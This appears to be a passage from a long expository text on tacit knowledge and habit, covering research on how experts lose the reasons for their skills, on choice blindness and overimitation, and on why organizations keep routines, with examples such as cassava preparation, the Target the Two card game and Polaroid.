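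People can evidently learn to run the factory without being able to state its rule, but this doesn't show that they follow the rule unconsciously. They could manage quite well by remembering cases, for example that hiring 700 or 800 workers was about right after 6,000 tons, and 900 after 9,000. Logan's instance theory would predict this, and someone who learned this way would fail a question about the formula because they had never used it. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, make the same objection to experiments in which people study strings of letters built by hidden rules. Good managers may also have less to report, since they spend most of their time near the target and see fewer of the situations that the questions cover. In later experiments with control tasks, people who controlled the system better had explored fewer of its possible changes of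 state, which supports this explanation.

It is clearer what typists must know, because nobody can type fast without knowing in some form where the keys are. Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, asked skilled typists to fill in the letters on a blank keyboard. The typists got 57% of the letters right, although they hit the correct key 94% of the time when typing. Their score rose to 79% when the experimenters asked about one key at a time.

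The typists might have known the layout once and forgotten it. To find out, the researchers had people practise on a Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the letters differently. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013), they could place only 17 letters after becoming reasonably proficient, about as many as on a QWERTY keyboard. The researchers conclude that novices don't seem to learn the locations explicitly. But Logan, who supervised the study, told Vanderbilt University that when he was a boy, typing classes began with memorizing the keyboard. A typist of his generation could have forgotten the layout since then, so failing the test doesn't by itself show that a typist never knew it.

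Typists can recover some of their missing knowledge of the keyboard by typing. Liu, Crump and Logan (2010), in *Do you know where your fingers have been?*, asked people to judge the direction from one key to another. Those who had to imagine the keyboard were slower and less accurate than those who could look at it or who typed the two letters first. An expert who cannot describe a skill may therefore still be able to demonstrate it and report what they did.

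### What surgeons leave out

Surgeons learn partly from textbooks and lectures, so much of what they know was once in words. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, presented in 2007, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three expert surgeons teaching a colonoscopy. They then interviewed the surgeons using cognitive task analysis, in which an interviewer takes an expert through a task and asks what they do and have to decide at each point. From the interviews, the researchers listed 26 steps, along with 16 decisions and other mental demands, and checked how many of each the surgeons had covered while teaching.

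| Surgeon | Steps described while teaching | Decision points described while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 43% |
| B | 30% | 25% |
| C | 26% | 38% |

In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe how to insert an emergency shunt into the femoral artery. Four trauma surgeons described the procedure from memory, five described it with instruments and visual aids in front of them, and only one was interviewed using cognitive task analysis. The interviewed surgeon gave the most complete account, while the other nine left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Handling the instruments helped surgeons remember more of the steps, much as typing helped the typists.

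The omissions do not prove that the surgeons had forgotten anything. The three who taught colonoscopy supplied the missing items when an interviewer asked, and they may have skipped some because they thought them obvious or were busy with the patient. The comparison also favours the interviews, since the researchers used them to build the list they scored the teaching against. Even so, a trainee who relied on the lesson alone would have missed more than half of the decisions, which trainees need to know when the next patient is different.

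### How doctors store their textbook science

Henny Boshuizen and Henk Schmidt proposed that as doctors gain experience, they bundle detailed scientific facts under clinical concepts and then reason with those concepts, a process known as knowledge encapsulation. When a patient who injects drugs has a fever and shaking chills, a student may work out how a dirty needle carries bacteria into the blood, how the bacteria multiply and how the body reacts. An experienced doctor instead thinks "sepsis" and starts looking for the source of the infection.

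In *On the role of biomedical knowledge in clinical reasoning by experts, intermediates and novices* (1992), Boshuizen and Schmidt asked medical students and family doctors to think aloud while they diagnosed a case of pancreatitis. The doctors mentioned less biomedical science than students who were well into their training, but when asked afterwards to explain the disease process, they showed deeper biomedical knowledge than the students. Someone with only the think-aloud record might have wrongly concluded that the doctors had forgotten the science.

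Boshuizen and Schmidt infer that experienced doctors can go back to the underlying science when a case is difficult or doesn't fit the usual picture. The 1992 study is better evidence that doctors can do this when asked than that they do it when they need to. A doctor who mistakes an unusual case for a routine one has no reason to go back to the science. Doctors may also keep more of their original knowledge than other experts do, because they still have to explain diseases to students and patients, whereas Anderson's caller no longer needs to recall the number she dials.

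### When people give the wrong reason

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their view, people explain their own behaviour using common-sense theories of what usually causes what, and they are right when the theory happens to fit.

Nisbett and Wilson's older evidence includes a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Most failed to find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Maier then casually set a cord in motion as he walked around the room. People typically started building the pendulum within 45 seconds, but even under persistent questioning fewer than a third mentioned the moving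 cord. One participant, a psychology professor, credited an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier had also shown some people a hint he knew to be useless, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the twirling had helped and the moving cord had not.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later named examples of various products. The pair "ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to make them think of Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the intended answer doubled, from 10% to 20%. Students could recall nearly all of the pairs but almost never gave one as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some of them may have been right, since 10% gave the intended answer without the cue. About half of those who gave it with the cue would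 probably have done so anyway, but we can't tell from the experiment which students they were.

In a third study, Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, but left out a passage about a baby's messy crib for some of them. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read it said it made the extract more moving. Students who had not read the passage expected it to have about the same effect as the readers reported. The readers therefore probably based their answers on the same theory of what makes a story moving as the other students, rather than on memory of their own reactions.

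Newell and Shanks dispute another well-known result, from a study in which Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. Newell and Shanks argue that position may not have been the shoppers' reason. If people look from left to right and prefer each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the last, they end up with the right-most pair and can truthfully say that they were judging quality. To show that the influence was unconscious, the interviewers would have had to ask about these comparisons. This is a good defence of the shoppers, although they were still wrong to think one pair was better.

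Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. They also admit that they were no better than the participants at predicting which details would have an effect.

### Defending a choice they had not made

Nisbett and Wilson could usually show only that a group was wrong about its reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show this for individuals. They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

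People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including everyone who reported a suspicion later raised the figure to no more than 26%. Even with unlimited time and faces that looked less alike, immediate detection did not rise above 27%. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards confirmed that people had not simply been afraid to mention something odd.

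Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces people had really chosen. Some explanations cited features that only the swapped-in face had, which cannot have been the reason for the choice. For example, one person who had picked a blonde woman said they chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original face, so a few people still had access to something about their real choice.

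*Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) reports a supermarket version with jam and tea, in which shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Neither experiment involved a skill, and people have little reason to remember how they made a quick choice between two strangers' faces. They may also have changed their minds when they saw the other face, in which case their reasons would be accurate about the new preference but not about the earlier choice. The experiments are good evidence that people can produce convincing reasons on the spot, but they don't show how often experts do this when explaining their work.

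### Better ways of asking

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon answered Nisbett and Wilson in 1980 with a theory of when verbal reports are reliable. They argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the time. People who simply speak their thoughts aloud while solving a problem may work more slowly but go through the same steps. A report made immediately afterwards is also useful, though less complete. Asking people why they did something, as Nisbett and Wilson mostly did, is riskier because the person may have to infer a cause they never attended to.

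Ericsson and Simon's theory also explains why practice makes thinking aloud less informative. An expert who has compiled a procedure attends to fewer steps and so has fewer thoughts to report. Even accurate reports can be misleading. The chess players who believed they were searching widely may have named every move they considered without realizing how few there were. It is therefore best to record someone's reasons for a procedure while they are still learning it.

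Newell and Shanks argue that experts also understand their own judgments better than older studies suggested. In these studies, researchers estimated from many decisions how much weight an expert gave to each piece of information, then compared these estimates with the weights the expert reported. For 13 stockbrokers, the correlation between the estimated and reported weights was only 0.34. But experts usually reported their weights once, after making all their judgments, and they may have confused what matters in general with what mattered to them.

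People do better on recognition tests. Newell and Shanks describe a study by Harries and colleagues in which doctors made prescribing decisions for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts, one of which showed the weights implied by their own decisions, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own weights. They included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. So doctors can recognize a pattern in their judgments long after making them. But people still miss some of the pattern. In two similar studies, the weights inferred from people's past judgments almost always predicted their other judgments better than the weights they reported.

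Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the choice-blindness experiment with 30 students. After one of the three swaps, the experimenter gave the photograph back face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before they could see it. The interviewer asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided, but never asked why they had made the choice. Students detected 80% of the swaps when they were interviewed this way, compared with 33% of the others.

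Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they make decisions but can become aware with expert guidance. However, the interviews may only have helped students remember the faces, which is all they needed to detect a swap. Half an hour spent recalling a face should help with that whether or not students also recover their reasons. An equally long interview about the face, with no questions about the decision, would be a useful control. The interviewer also knew which photographs had been swapped, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces. Still, the students had the information they needed to detect most of the swaps, and without help they usually did not use it.

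### Can an invented reason be useful?

The psychologist Fiery Cushman defends invented reasons in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020). He observes that instincts, habits and social norms often produce sensible behaviour without any reasoning. When people then work out which beliefs and desires would have justified the behaviour, their account of why they acted may be false, but it can turn information implicit in the behaviour into beliefs they can reason with and pass on. Suppose the driver has taken the old road for years without thinking, and when a colleague asks why, she decides it must be because the road is reliable. She had never thought this before, but the road may well be reliable, because it probably wouldn't have become a habit if it had often made her late.

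Cushman's argument works only if the behaviour still suits the circumstances. If a new road is faster, a driver who infers from her habit that the old one must be best forms a false belief. She may then find the habit harder to give up because she has an argument for it.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, found that a false belief about a choice can affect later choices. When people saw the same pairs of faces again, they were more likely to choose a face they had rejected if the experimenter had passed it off as their choice. Believing they had chosen the face may have been enough to cause this, even without made-up reasons for the choice.

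### Is the rationale still stored?

People who give no reason, or a wrong one, may still remember the original rationale. The typists showed more knowledge when the experimenters asked about single keys, and the surgeons did when an interviewer took them through the operation. Even someone who gives the correct reason may have just worked it out. What to ask the driver next therefore depends on the driver's first answer.

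| Her answer when a passenger asks why she takes the old road | What remains unclear | What the passenger could ask next |
|---|---|---|
| "It's the way to work." | Whether she has forgotten the level crossing or only needs a reminder | Which of these mattered when you chose it: a crossing, a toll or roadworks? |
| "I like the view." | Whether she also remembers the crossing | What did you compare when you first moved here? |
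| "It avoids the level crossing." | Whether she remembered this or has just inferred it, and whether it still affects what she does | Which way would you go if the railway closed? |

The list of possible reasons should include some false ones, because Maier's participants readily accepted a useless hint as the explanation. Even if the driver picks the crossing and says she would change roads once the railway closed, the passenger has learned only that the reason is still available to her when someone asks. To find out whether it still guides her driving, the passenger would have to see which way she goes on an ordinary day after the railway closes.

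## Why do people copy steps whose purpose they do not know?

The driver who avoids the level crossing once knew why she did it, even if she has since forgotten. Suppose her son learns the route to work by following her car. He turns at the same junctions, but he has never compared the roads and nobody has told him about the crossing. He has learned the procedure without ever knowing the reason for it, much like a student model that trains only on a teacher's answers.

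Psychologists study this kind of learning with puzzle boxes because they can add a step that does nothing and count who copies it. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, used two boxes that were identical except that one was clear and the other opaque. The reward lay in a tube behind a small door at the front, and a metal rod could pull it out. A bolt covered a hole in the top, but a barrier below the hole kept the rod away from the reward. The demonstrator removed the bolt, pushed the rod into the top hole, then opened the door and used the rod to fetch the reward. With the clear box, anyone could see that the steps at the top achieved nothing.

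The participants were 12 chimpanzees aged two to six from a Ugandan sanctuary and 16 Scottish nursery children aged three and four. They watched three demonstrations before their first attempt, and each had three attempts with each box. The table shows the median share of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees who began with the opaque box | 59% | 6% |
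| Chimpanzees who began with the clear box | 8% | 0% |
| Children who began with the opaque box | 71% | 80% |
| Children who began with the clear box | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless steps when they could not see inside the box and mostly skipped them when they could. Those who began with the clear box kept skipping the steps with the opaque one. They may have remembered how the mechanism worked, or they may have been repeating what had just succeeded. The children copied the steps with both boxes.

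Children in a pilot study had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her, so in the main study she told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, then left the room during each attempt. They still copied her. Psychologists call this overimitation, or copying steps that visibly contribute nothing to the result. Copying with the opaque box doesn't count, because a learner who can't see the mechanism has good reason to repeat every step.

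Clay and Tennie, in *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?*, object that the chimpanzees already knew how to use sticks, so they may have copied where the rod went rather than what the demonstrator did with it. In their own test, the demonstrator made hand gestures, such as rubbing the top of a small wooden box with the back of one hand and then rotating the wrist in the air, before opening the box to show a treat. Participants then received a replica that did not open. Of the 53 children who saw gestures, 42 copied at least one and 15 copied both, while none of the 46 bonobos copied any. Science News' *When kids imitate others, they're just being human* describes one bonobo that skipped the gestures and tried to pry the box open.

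The demonstrator was human, so only the children watched a member of their own species. But the result agrees with the touch-screen studies in which baboons and capuchins took a shortcut that most people ignored. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review, also found no good evidence that apes copy visibly irrelevant actions.

Adults overimitate too. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* (2012) cites studies in which adults copied useless tool actions more faithfully than preschool children did. It is less clear how universal overimitation is. Berl and Hewlett (2015) point out in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu* that the non-Western groups in earlier studies all had a history of close contact with Western cultures.

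### Teaching children to spot the useless steps

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to discourage children from copying pointless steps. They showed 63 children aged three to five how to get a toy dinosaur out of household containers, adding pointless steps such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. The experimenter asked which steps had been "silly", praised correct answers and corrected wrong ones. He then opened an unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle object, again adding a pointless step, and left the room while the child tried it.

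The children, including those who had done best in the training, still copied the pointless steps. Few children in a separate group, who had not seen the experimenter open the objects, used the irrelevant parts, so the objects were not too hard for the children.

Afterwards, the experimenter told each child that the study was over, pretended to be in a hurry, and asked the child to check whether his assistant had put the toys back. The children copied less on one of the three objects, but not significantly less on the other two. In a further experiment, he warned 29 other children that he might do something silly and told them not to copy it. They copied about as often as the children who had not been warned.

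With so few children, a moderate drop could easily have gone unnoticed. A 2015 experiment by McGuigan and Robertson also casts doubt on whether the copying persists after a study officially ends. Most children copied useless steps during the experiment but switched to the efficient method once it was declared over, according to *Over-imitation*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues.

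### Mistaken belief, conformity or a rule

Lyons and his colleagues think that children who copy useless actions are making a causal mistake. On their account, a child who watches an adult deliberately operate an unfamiliar object automatically treats every action as part of how the object works. Their best evidence comes from a test in which the experimenter performed a useless action on one half of an object, then took a toy out of the other half. Children often copied the useless action when a connector joined the halves. When there was a gap between the halves, so that the action could not have affected the toy, they performed it no more often than children who had never seen it. The comparison involved only 29 children and was barely significant (p = 0.04), but the result is hard to explain if children simply enjoy copying.

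The way children copied also fits this account. On one object, the experimenter turned a basket by an awkward handle, though turning it did nothing to release the toy. Lyons and colleagues found that 78% of the children who copied this step used an easier grip. They made the step easier but still did it, as people would if they thought it was necessary.

Other children evidently know that the actions they copy are useless. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) tested five- to eight-year-olds with simple, familiar objects. According to Hoehl and colleagues, those who copied a useless action were more likely than the others to call it silly afterwards. In another study, children copied actions that the adult performed only after reaching the goal, when the actions could no longer help.

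A second explanation is that children copy to please the adult or to be like them. In a study by Nielsen and Blank, children watched one adult open a container with useless steps and another open it without them. One adult then left, and the children used the method of the one who stayed. This is good evidence that children adjust to their audience, but people also copy when there is nobody to please. In *Social Learning in the Real-World* (Whiten and colleagues, 2016), a stranger opened a transparent puzzle box in front of zoo visitors who did not know they were in an experiment, and both children and adults copied the useless steps. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children at first copied an unkind adult as readily as a kind one, which we would not expect if they were copying to make friends.

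Children may instead believe they are learning a rule about how people ought to do something. The strongest evidence is that they scold puppets for leaving out a useless step and call the shorter method wrong. A child who only wants the adult's approval has no obvious reason to correct a puppet. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) found that children complained less when the puppet acted in a different context from the original demonstration, as if the rule applied only to a particular game. The gap between the two halves of the object is harder to explain this way, because a rule could just as well require an action with no physical effect.

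Hoehl and colleagues suggest that the result depends on social pressure. In the experiment with the gap, the children were alone, and the experimenter had praised them during training for spotting silly steps. In Clay and Tennie's study, the demonstrator stayed, and most children copied gestures that could not have opened the box. It seems most plausible that a mistaken belief about causes can sustain copying when nobody is watching, while social pressure and rules also lead people to copy steps that obviously do nothing.

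The explanation matters to anyone who wants to change the behaviour. The driver's son may think the other roads don't reach the office, in which case a map would help. If he thinks his mother would mind if he took one, he needs her permission instead.

Copiers might also work out for themselves which steps to drop. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a theory in which learners copy everything first and refine it later. But any refinement seems slow. In *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information* (2022), people performed 46% of the unnecessary steps on their first attempt at a puzzle box and 38% on their third.

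### When leaving out a step is dangerous

Copying looks foolish in puzzle-box experiments because the experimenter has made sure that the extra step is useless. Many real practices are causally opaque, meaning that the people who follow them cannot see what each step contributes. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them.

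Boiling the root removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness. A cook who only boiled it would save hours of work, and her family would seem well. But enough cyanide would remain to harm them gradually, and goitre or nerve damage might not appear for years. By then, she would have little reason to connect the illness with the steps she had dropped.

Trial and error is impractical under these conditions. Suppose the cook suspects that four steps are pointless, but the harm from omitting any one of them would take five years to appear. Testing them one at a time would take twenty years and could harm her family. Copying is a better choice. She should keep a step whenever *pH* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that the step matters, *H* is the harm from omitting it if it does, and *c* is the effort it takes, measured in the same units as *H*. If the harm is a thousand times the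 effort, even a 1-in-500 chance that the step matters justifies keeping it.

Henrich adds that the Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century but not the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of Africa. This supports his argument, but missing knowledge is unlikely to be the only cause, because hunger also leads people to shorten the preparation. The example holds even if the cooks know that the raw root is poisonous, as long as they don't know which step removes the poison.

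### Better wheels without better theories

If nobody understood the cassava method, nobody could have designed it, so it must have developed some other way. One view is that people produce good tools because they reason well about causes. The rival view is that tools such as bows and kayaks have too many interacting features for people to work out by reasoning, and that they improve because each generation keeps small changes that happen to work.

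*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested the second view with a wheel that rolled down a sloping rail. Participants tried to make the wheel faster by moving four weights along its spokes. They worked in chains, so each person after the first could build on settings the previous person had tried.

According to CNRS, the French national research organisation, two features determine the wheel's speed. One is its moment of inertia, *I*, which is smaller when the weights are near the axle. A balanced wheel of mass *m* that rolls on a radius *r* and drops a height *h* reaches a speed of

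*v* = √(2*gh* / (1 + *I*/*mr*²)),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Moving the weights inwards so that *I*/*mr*² falls from 0.8 to 0.5, for example, makes the wheel about 10% faster. The other feature is the centre of mass, because a wheel that starts with more weight at the top accelerates faster. But putting more weight at the top means moving a weight outwards there, which increases *I*. The best setting is therefore a compromise that few people would guess.

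The researchers measured understanding by showing participants ten pairs of wheels and asking them to predict which wheel in each pair would be faster. The wheels differed in moment of inertia in five pairs and in centre of mass in the other five. As the researchers had predicted before the experiment, the wheels became faster along the chains but the participants' understanding did not improve.

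In another condition, participants could also pass on a theory of how the wheel worked, which did not noticeably speed up progress. Derex and colleagues report that most theories were simplistic and concerned one salient feature, and that inheriting one narrowed what the next person tried. For instance, someone who hears that only the distance from the axle matters has no reason to try moving a single weight. So a poor explanation can be worse than none. A correct explanation might still have helped, but participants rarely had one to pass on.

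*Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak and colleagues, 2021) disputes the main result. It reports a partial replication in which people's understanding improved along with the wheel. Together, the two experiments suggest that a technology can improve without people understanding it better, but not that this usually happens.

In *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology*, Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021) asked Hadza bow makers in Tanzania how a bow's design affects its performance. The makers understood some of the mechanics but not all. Robert Boyd also worked on the wheel experiment, so the bow study qualifies that work more than it rebuts it. A bow maker may reason about the parts he understands and copy the rest. We also can't infer from his knowledge how his ancestors arrived at the design, since he may have worked out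 the reasons from a bow that was already good.

### What copying preserves

When people copy steps without knowing the reasons for them, they also preserve steps that never helped. Hoehl and colleagues describe an extreme example, the Melanesian cargo cults, whose members built wooden planes and radio stations and drilled with wooden bayonets, hoping their ancestors would send them goods. They had seen Europeans do such things before cargo arrived, but had never seen the factories that produced it. A useless step can persist as long as it takes little time or effort and the people who perform it don't compare their results with those of people who skip it.

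People who copy a useful step without knowing its purpose may also fail to adjust it when conditions change. Suppose a cassava cook switches to a sweet variety with very little cyanide. She can go on grating, washing and waiting for two days without learning from the finished food that she could stop. If a drought instead doubles the cyanide in her usual roots, two days may no longer be long enough, even though she follows the method exactly and the bread tastes the same. If she knew that the waiting removed poison, she would at least have a reason to ask whether this year's roots needed longer.

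## Why do organizations keep routines after the reasons for them have gone?

The driver's son learned his route from one person, and he could still ask her about it. In an organization, a procedure may pass through so many people that nobody who chose it still works there. For example, a haulage firm's first dispatcher might send every lorry by the ring road because the bridge into town is too weak. She writes that route into the daily schedule, which she uses to train her successor. Twenty years later, the firm has its fifth dispatcher and the council has rebuilt the bridge, but the lorries still take the ring road.

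The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, whose 1982 book made routines central to the study of firms, used the word "routine" for any regular and predictable pattern in a firm's behavior. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) also uses it for rules, strategies, technologies and the beliefs that support them. Routines can survive a complete change of staff because organizations keep them in rule books, files, training and shared habits. Newcomers receive "the lessons, but not the history", as Levitt and March put it. A firm can lose the reason for a routine on the day one employee retires, whereas Anderson's caller forgets a phone number slowly, through disuse.

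Levitt and March describe several things that then keep the routine going. People recall a specific routine they use every day more easily than the general one it belongs to, so everyone at the haulage firm knows the schedule and few remember the policy on weak bridges. A department responsible for a rule tends to defend it. When business is good, almost anything a firm does appears to work, and the firm credits whatever routines it was using, which Levitt and March call superstitious learning. When a policy fails, its supporters are likely to conclude that the firm did not pursue it vigorously enough.

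### The competency trap

A firm can also keep an inferior routine because it has become good at it. Early evidence of how much practice matters came from aircraft factories, where the labour cost of the *n*th airframe was roughly *C*₁*n*^(−*a*), with *C*₁ the cost of the first and *a* a constant. If *a* is 0.32, for example, each doubling of total output cuts the labour cost by about a fifth. A new method therefore has to compete with one the firm has already practised. In a competency trap, an organization gets good results with an inferior procedure, so it keeps using that procedure and never gets enough experience with a better one to make switching worthwhile.

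In the following example, the old routine pays 10 each time. The new one pays 7 at first and gains 1 with each use.

| Use | Old routine pays | New routine pays | Old routine, total | New routine, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 30 | 24 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 34 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 50 | 45 |
| 6 | 10 | 12 | 60 | 57 |
| 7 | 10 | 13 | 70 | 70 |
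| 8 | 10 | 14 | 80 | 84 |

The new routine's total payoff matches the old one's after seven uses and exceeds it from then on. But a firm that compares only today's payoffs sees 7 against 10 and never switches. A firm that tries the new routine three times gets 7, 8 and 9, all below the usual 10, and may reasonably call the trial a failure. If the firm judges a manager after five uses of the new routine, her total is still 5 behind.

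Levitt and March point out that fast learning can help or hurt. If the firm improves faster within the new routine, gaining 2 with each use, the totals are level after only four uses. But if it chooses between routines quickly, on early results, it is more likely to settle on the wrong one. The size of the difference also matters, since the firm would need no patience with a new routine that yielded 11 on its first use.

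In a 1991 paper, James March generalized the problem as a trade-off between exploitation (using and refining what an organization already knows) and exploration (trying things whose value it doesn't know). Exploitation usually brings rewards sooner and with more certainty, so an organization that learns from its results tends to explore too little. But exploring all the time is no better, because a firm that dropped every new routine after four uses would always be learning a new one and would never earn more than 10.

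The firm in the table also has an excuse, because it cannot see the later rows in advance. Suppose it expects to use the routine 20 times, and the new one will either stay at 7 or improve by 1 with each use until it levels off at 12. The firm can find out which by using the new routine twice. If it doesn't improve, the firm can return to the old routine and end up with 194 instead of 200. If it does, the firm ends up with 225. The trial is therefore worth making if the chance of improvement is above 6/31, or about one in five. A firm that declines may be choosing sensibly, but if it never makes such trials, it cannot learn how often they succeed.

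### Routines in a card game

It is hard to tell in real firms whether a routine persists through habit, politics or good judgement. Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan therefore created small routines in the laboratory, using a two-player card game called Target the Two, and reported the results in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994).

The game uses the 2, 3 and 4 of clubs and the same cards in hearts. Each of the two players holds one card, and the other four lie on the board, one in the target position, one face up beside it and two face down. The players win together by getting the 2 of hearts into the target position. They take turns to swap the card they hold for one on the board, or pass. Every move costs the pair money, and they may not talk. One player, the Colorkeeper, can swap with the target card only if the two cards have the same colour, and the other,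 the Numberkeeper, only if they have the same number.

When the 4 of clubs is the target card, there are two efficient ways to win:

- In the clubs route, the Colorkeeper replaces it with the 2 of clubs, and the Numberkeeper then replaces that with the 2 of hearts.
- In the hearts route, the Numberkeeper replaces it with the 4 of hearts, and the Colorkeeper finishes with the 2 of hearts.

Cohen and Bacdayan's pairs became faster and more reliable, and began to repeat whole sequences of moves, sometimes on deals the sequence did not suit. The median pair solved more than a quarter of its hands with one sequence, in which both players began by taking the face-up card. The more a pair relied on this sequence, the more moves it needed over the tournament. Cohen and Bacdayan argue that each player stores their part of the routine as procedural knowledge. If so, an organizational routine is a set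 of compiled procedures held by different people, in which each person's action cues the next person's.

In *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts* (1997), Egidi and Narduzzo tested whether early experience determines which routine a pair of players keeps. They gave 60 pairs 15 training hands. The clubs route was more efficient on every training hand for one group, and the hearts route was more efficient on every hand for the other. Both groups then played the same 27 random hands. Neither group had learned a generally superior method, since each route is better on 54 of the 120 deals that allow both, and they tie on the other 12.

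The groups kept to what they had learned (p < 0.0001). On some of the later deals, most pairs in one group took the clubs route while most in the other took the hearts route. Egidi and Narduzzo also sorted the pairs by their moves, and their counts add up to 58 of the 60 pairs.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Hands played by the clubs route | Moves per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to the clubs route | 12 | 92% | 6.1 |
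| Kept to the hearts route | 15 | 14% | 6.0 |
| Used both and coordinated well | 11 | 42% | 6.2 |
| Helped each other find cards first | 12 | 60% | 6.6 |
| Only one player had found the second route | 8 | 24% | 6.1 |

Twenty-seven pairs were locked into one route, but they needed no more moves than the pairs that used both, because a flexible partner's moves are harder to interpret. If the Colorkeeper takes the face-up card, the Numberkeeper can't always tell whether the Colorkeeper wanted that card or was putting down a card for the Numberkeeper to use. Two players who always take the clubs route don't have this problem. Egidi and Narduzzo conclude that when players cannot reliably interpret all the available information, a fixed routine is more efficient than trying to use it. A pair that knew both routes and made no mistakes should usually do better, though few pairs played that well.

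In each of the eight pairs in the last row, one player had found the second route but could not use it alone or explain it to a partner who knew only the first. Individual puzzle solvers don't have this difficulty. A dispatcher who learns that the bridge is safe faces a similar one if the drivers, customers and loading crew all plan their day around the ring road.

Uniform training seems to explain much of the lock-in. Egidi's *Routines, hierarchies of problems, procedural behaviour* (1994) repeated the original experiment without a special training phase, and only a few pairs kept to one route. The hearts route was the better choice on 35% of those hands, and most pairs used it about that often. The players in the later study may have been no more rigid than these, but they had trained on 15 hands in which looking for another route would have gained them nothing.

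People also persist with routines when they play alone, so coordination is not the whole explanation either. In *Target-the-Two*, Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni (2022) gave a one-player version of the game to 480 people at a folk festival in southern Italy. One strategy was best for the 16 training hands, and the next 16 hands were random. Several players kept using the familiar strategy after it stopped being the best, including some who had mastered the training hands. Among players who had not mastered the training hands, those who stuck to one strategy performed better. Among players who had mastered them, those who varied their strategy needed fewer moves but took longer, so overall performance was about equal.

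Both routes always lead to a win in these games, so the later hands resemble Luchins's critical problems, not his extinction problem. They show that groups overlook better methods, but not whether groups keep using one that has stopped working.

### Polaroid and its film

Polaroid is a well-known example of a firm that kept its beliefs after the conditions that had made them sensible had changed. In 2000, Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti published a history of its move into digital imaging. For decades, Polaroid had sold instant cameras cheaply and made its profit on the film. It invested heavily in digital technology during the 1980s, and by 1992 its engineers had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera. But senior managers expected customers to go on wanting prints and were reluctant to support a product that would not sell film. Polaroid did not bring a digital camera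 to market until 1996, by which time it had many competitors, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

Polaroid acquired the new technical skills, so its case differs somewhat from the competency trap in the table. According to Tripsas and Gavetti, the obstacle was the managers' belief about how a photography company makes money. That belief had a sound basis while every photograph used up a sheet of film. Digital cameras removed that basis, but managers still relied on the belief when deciding which projects to support.

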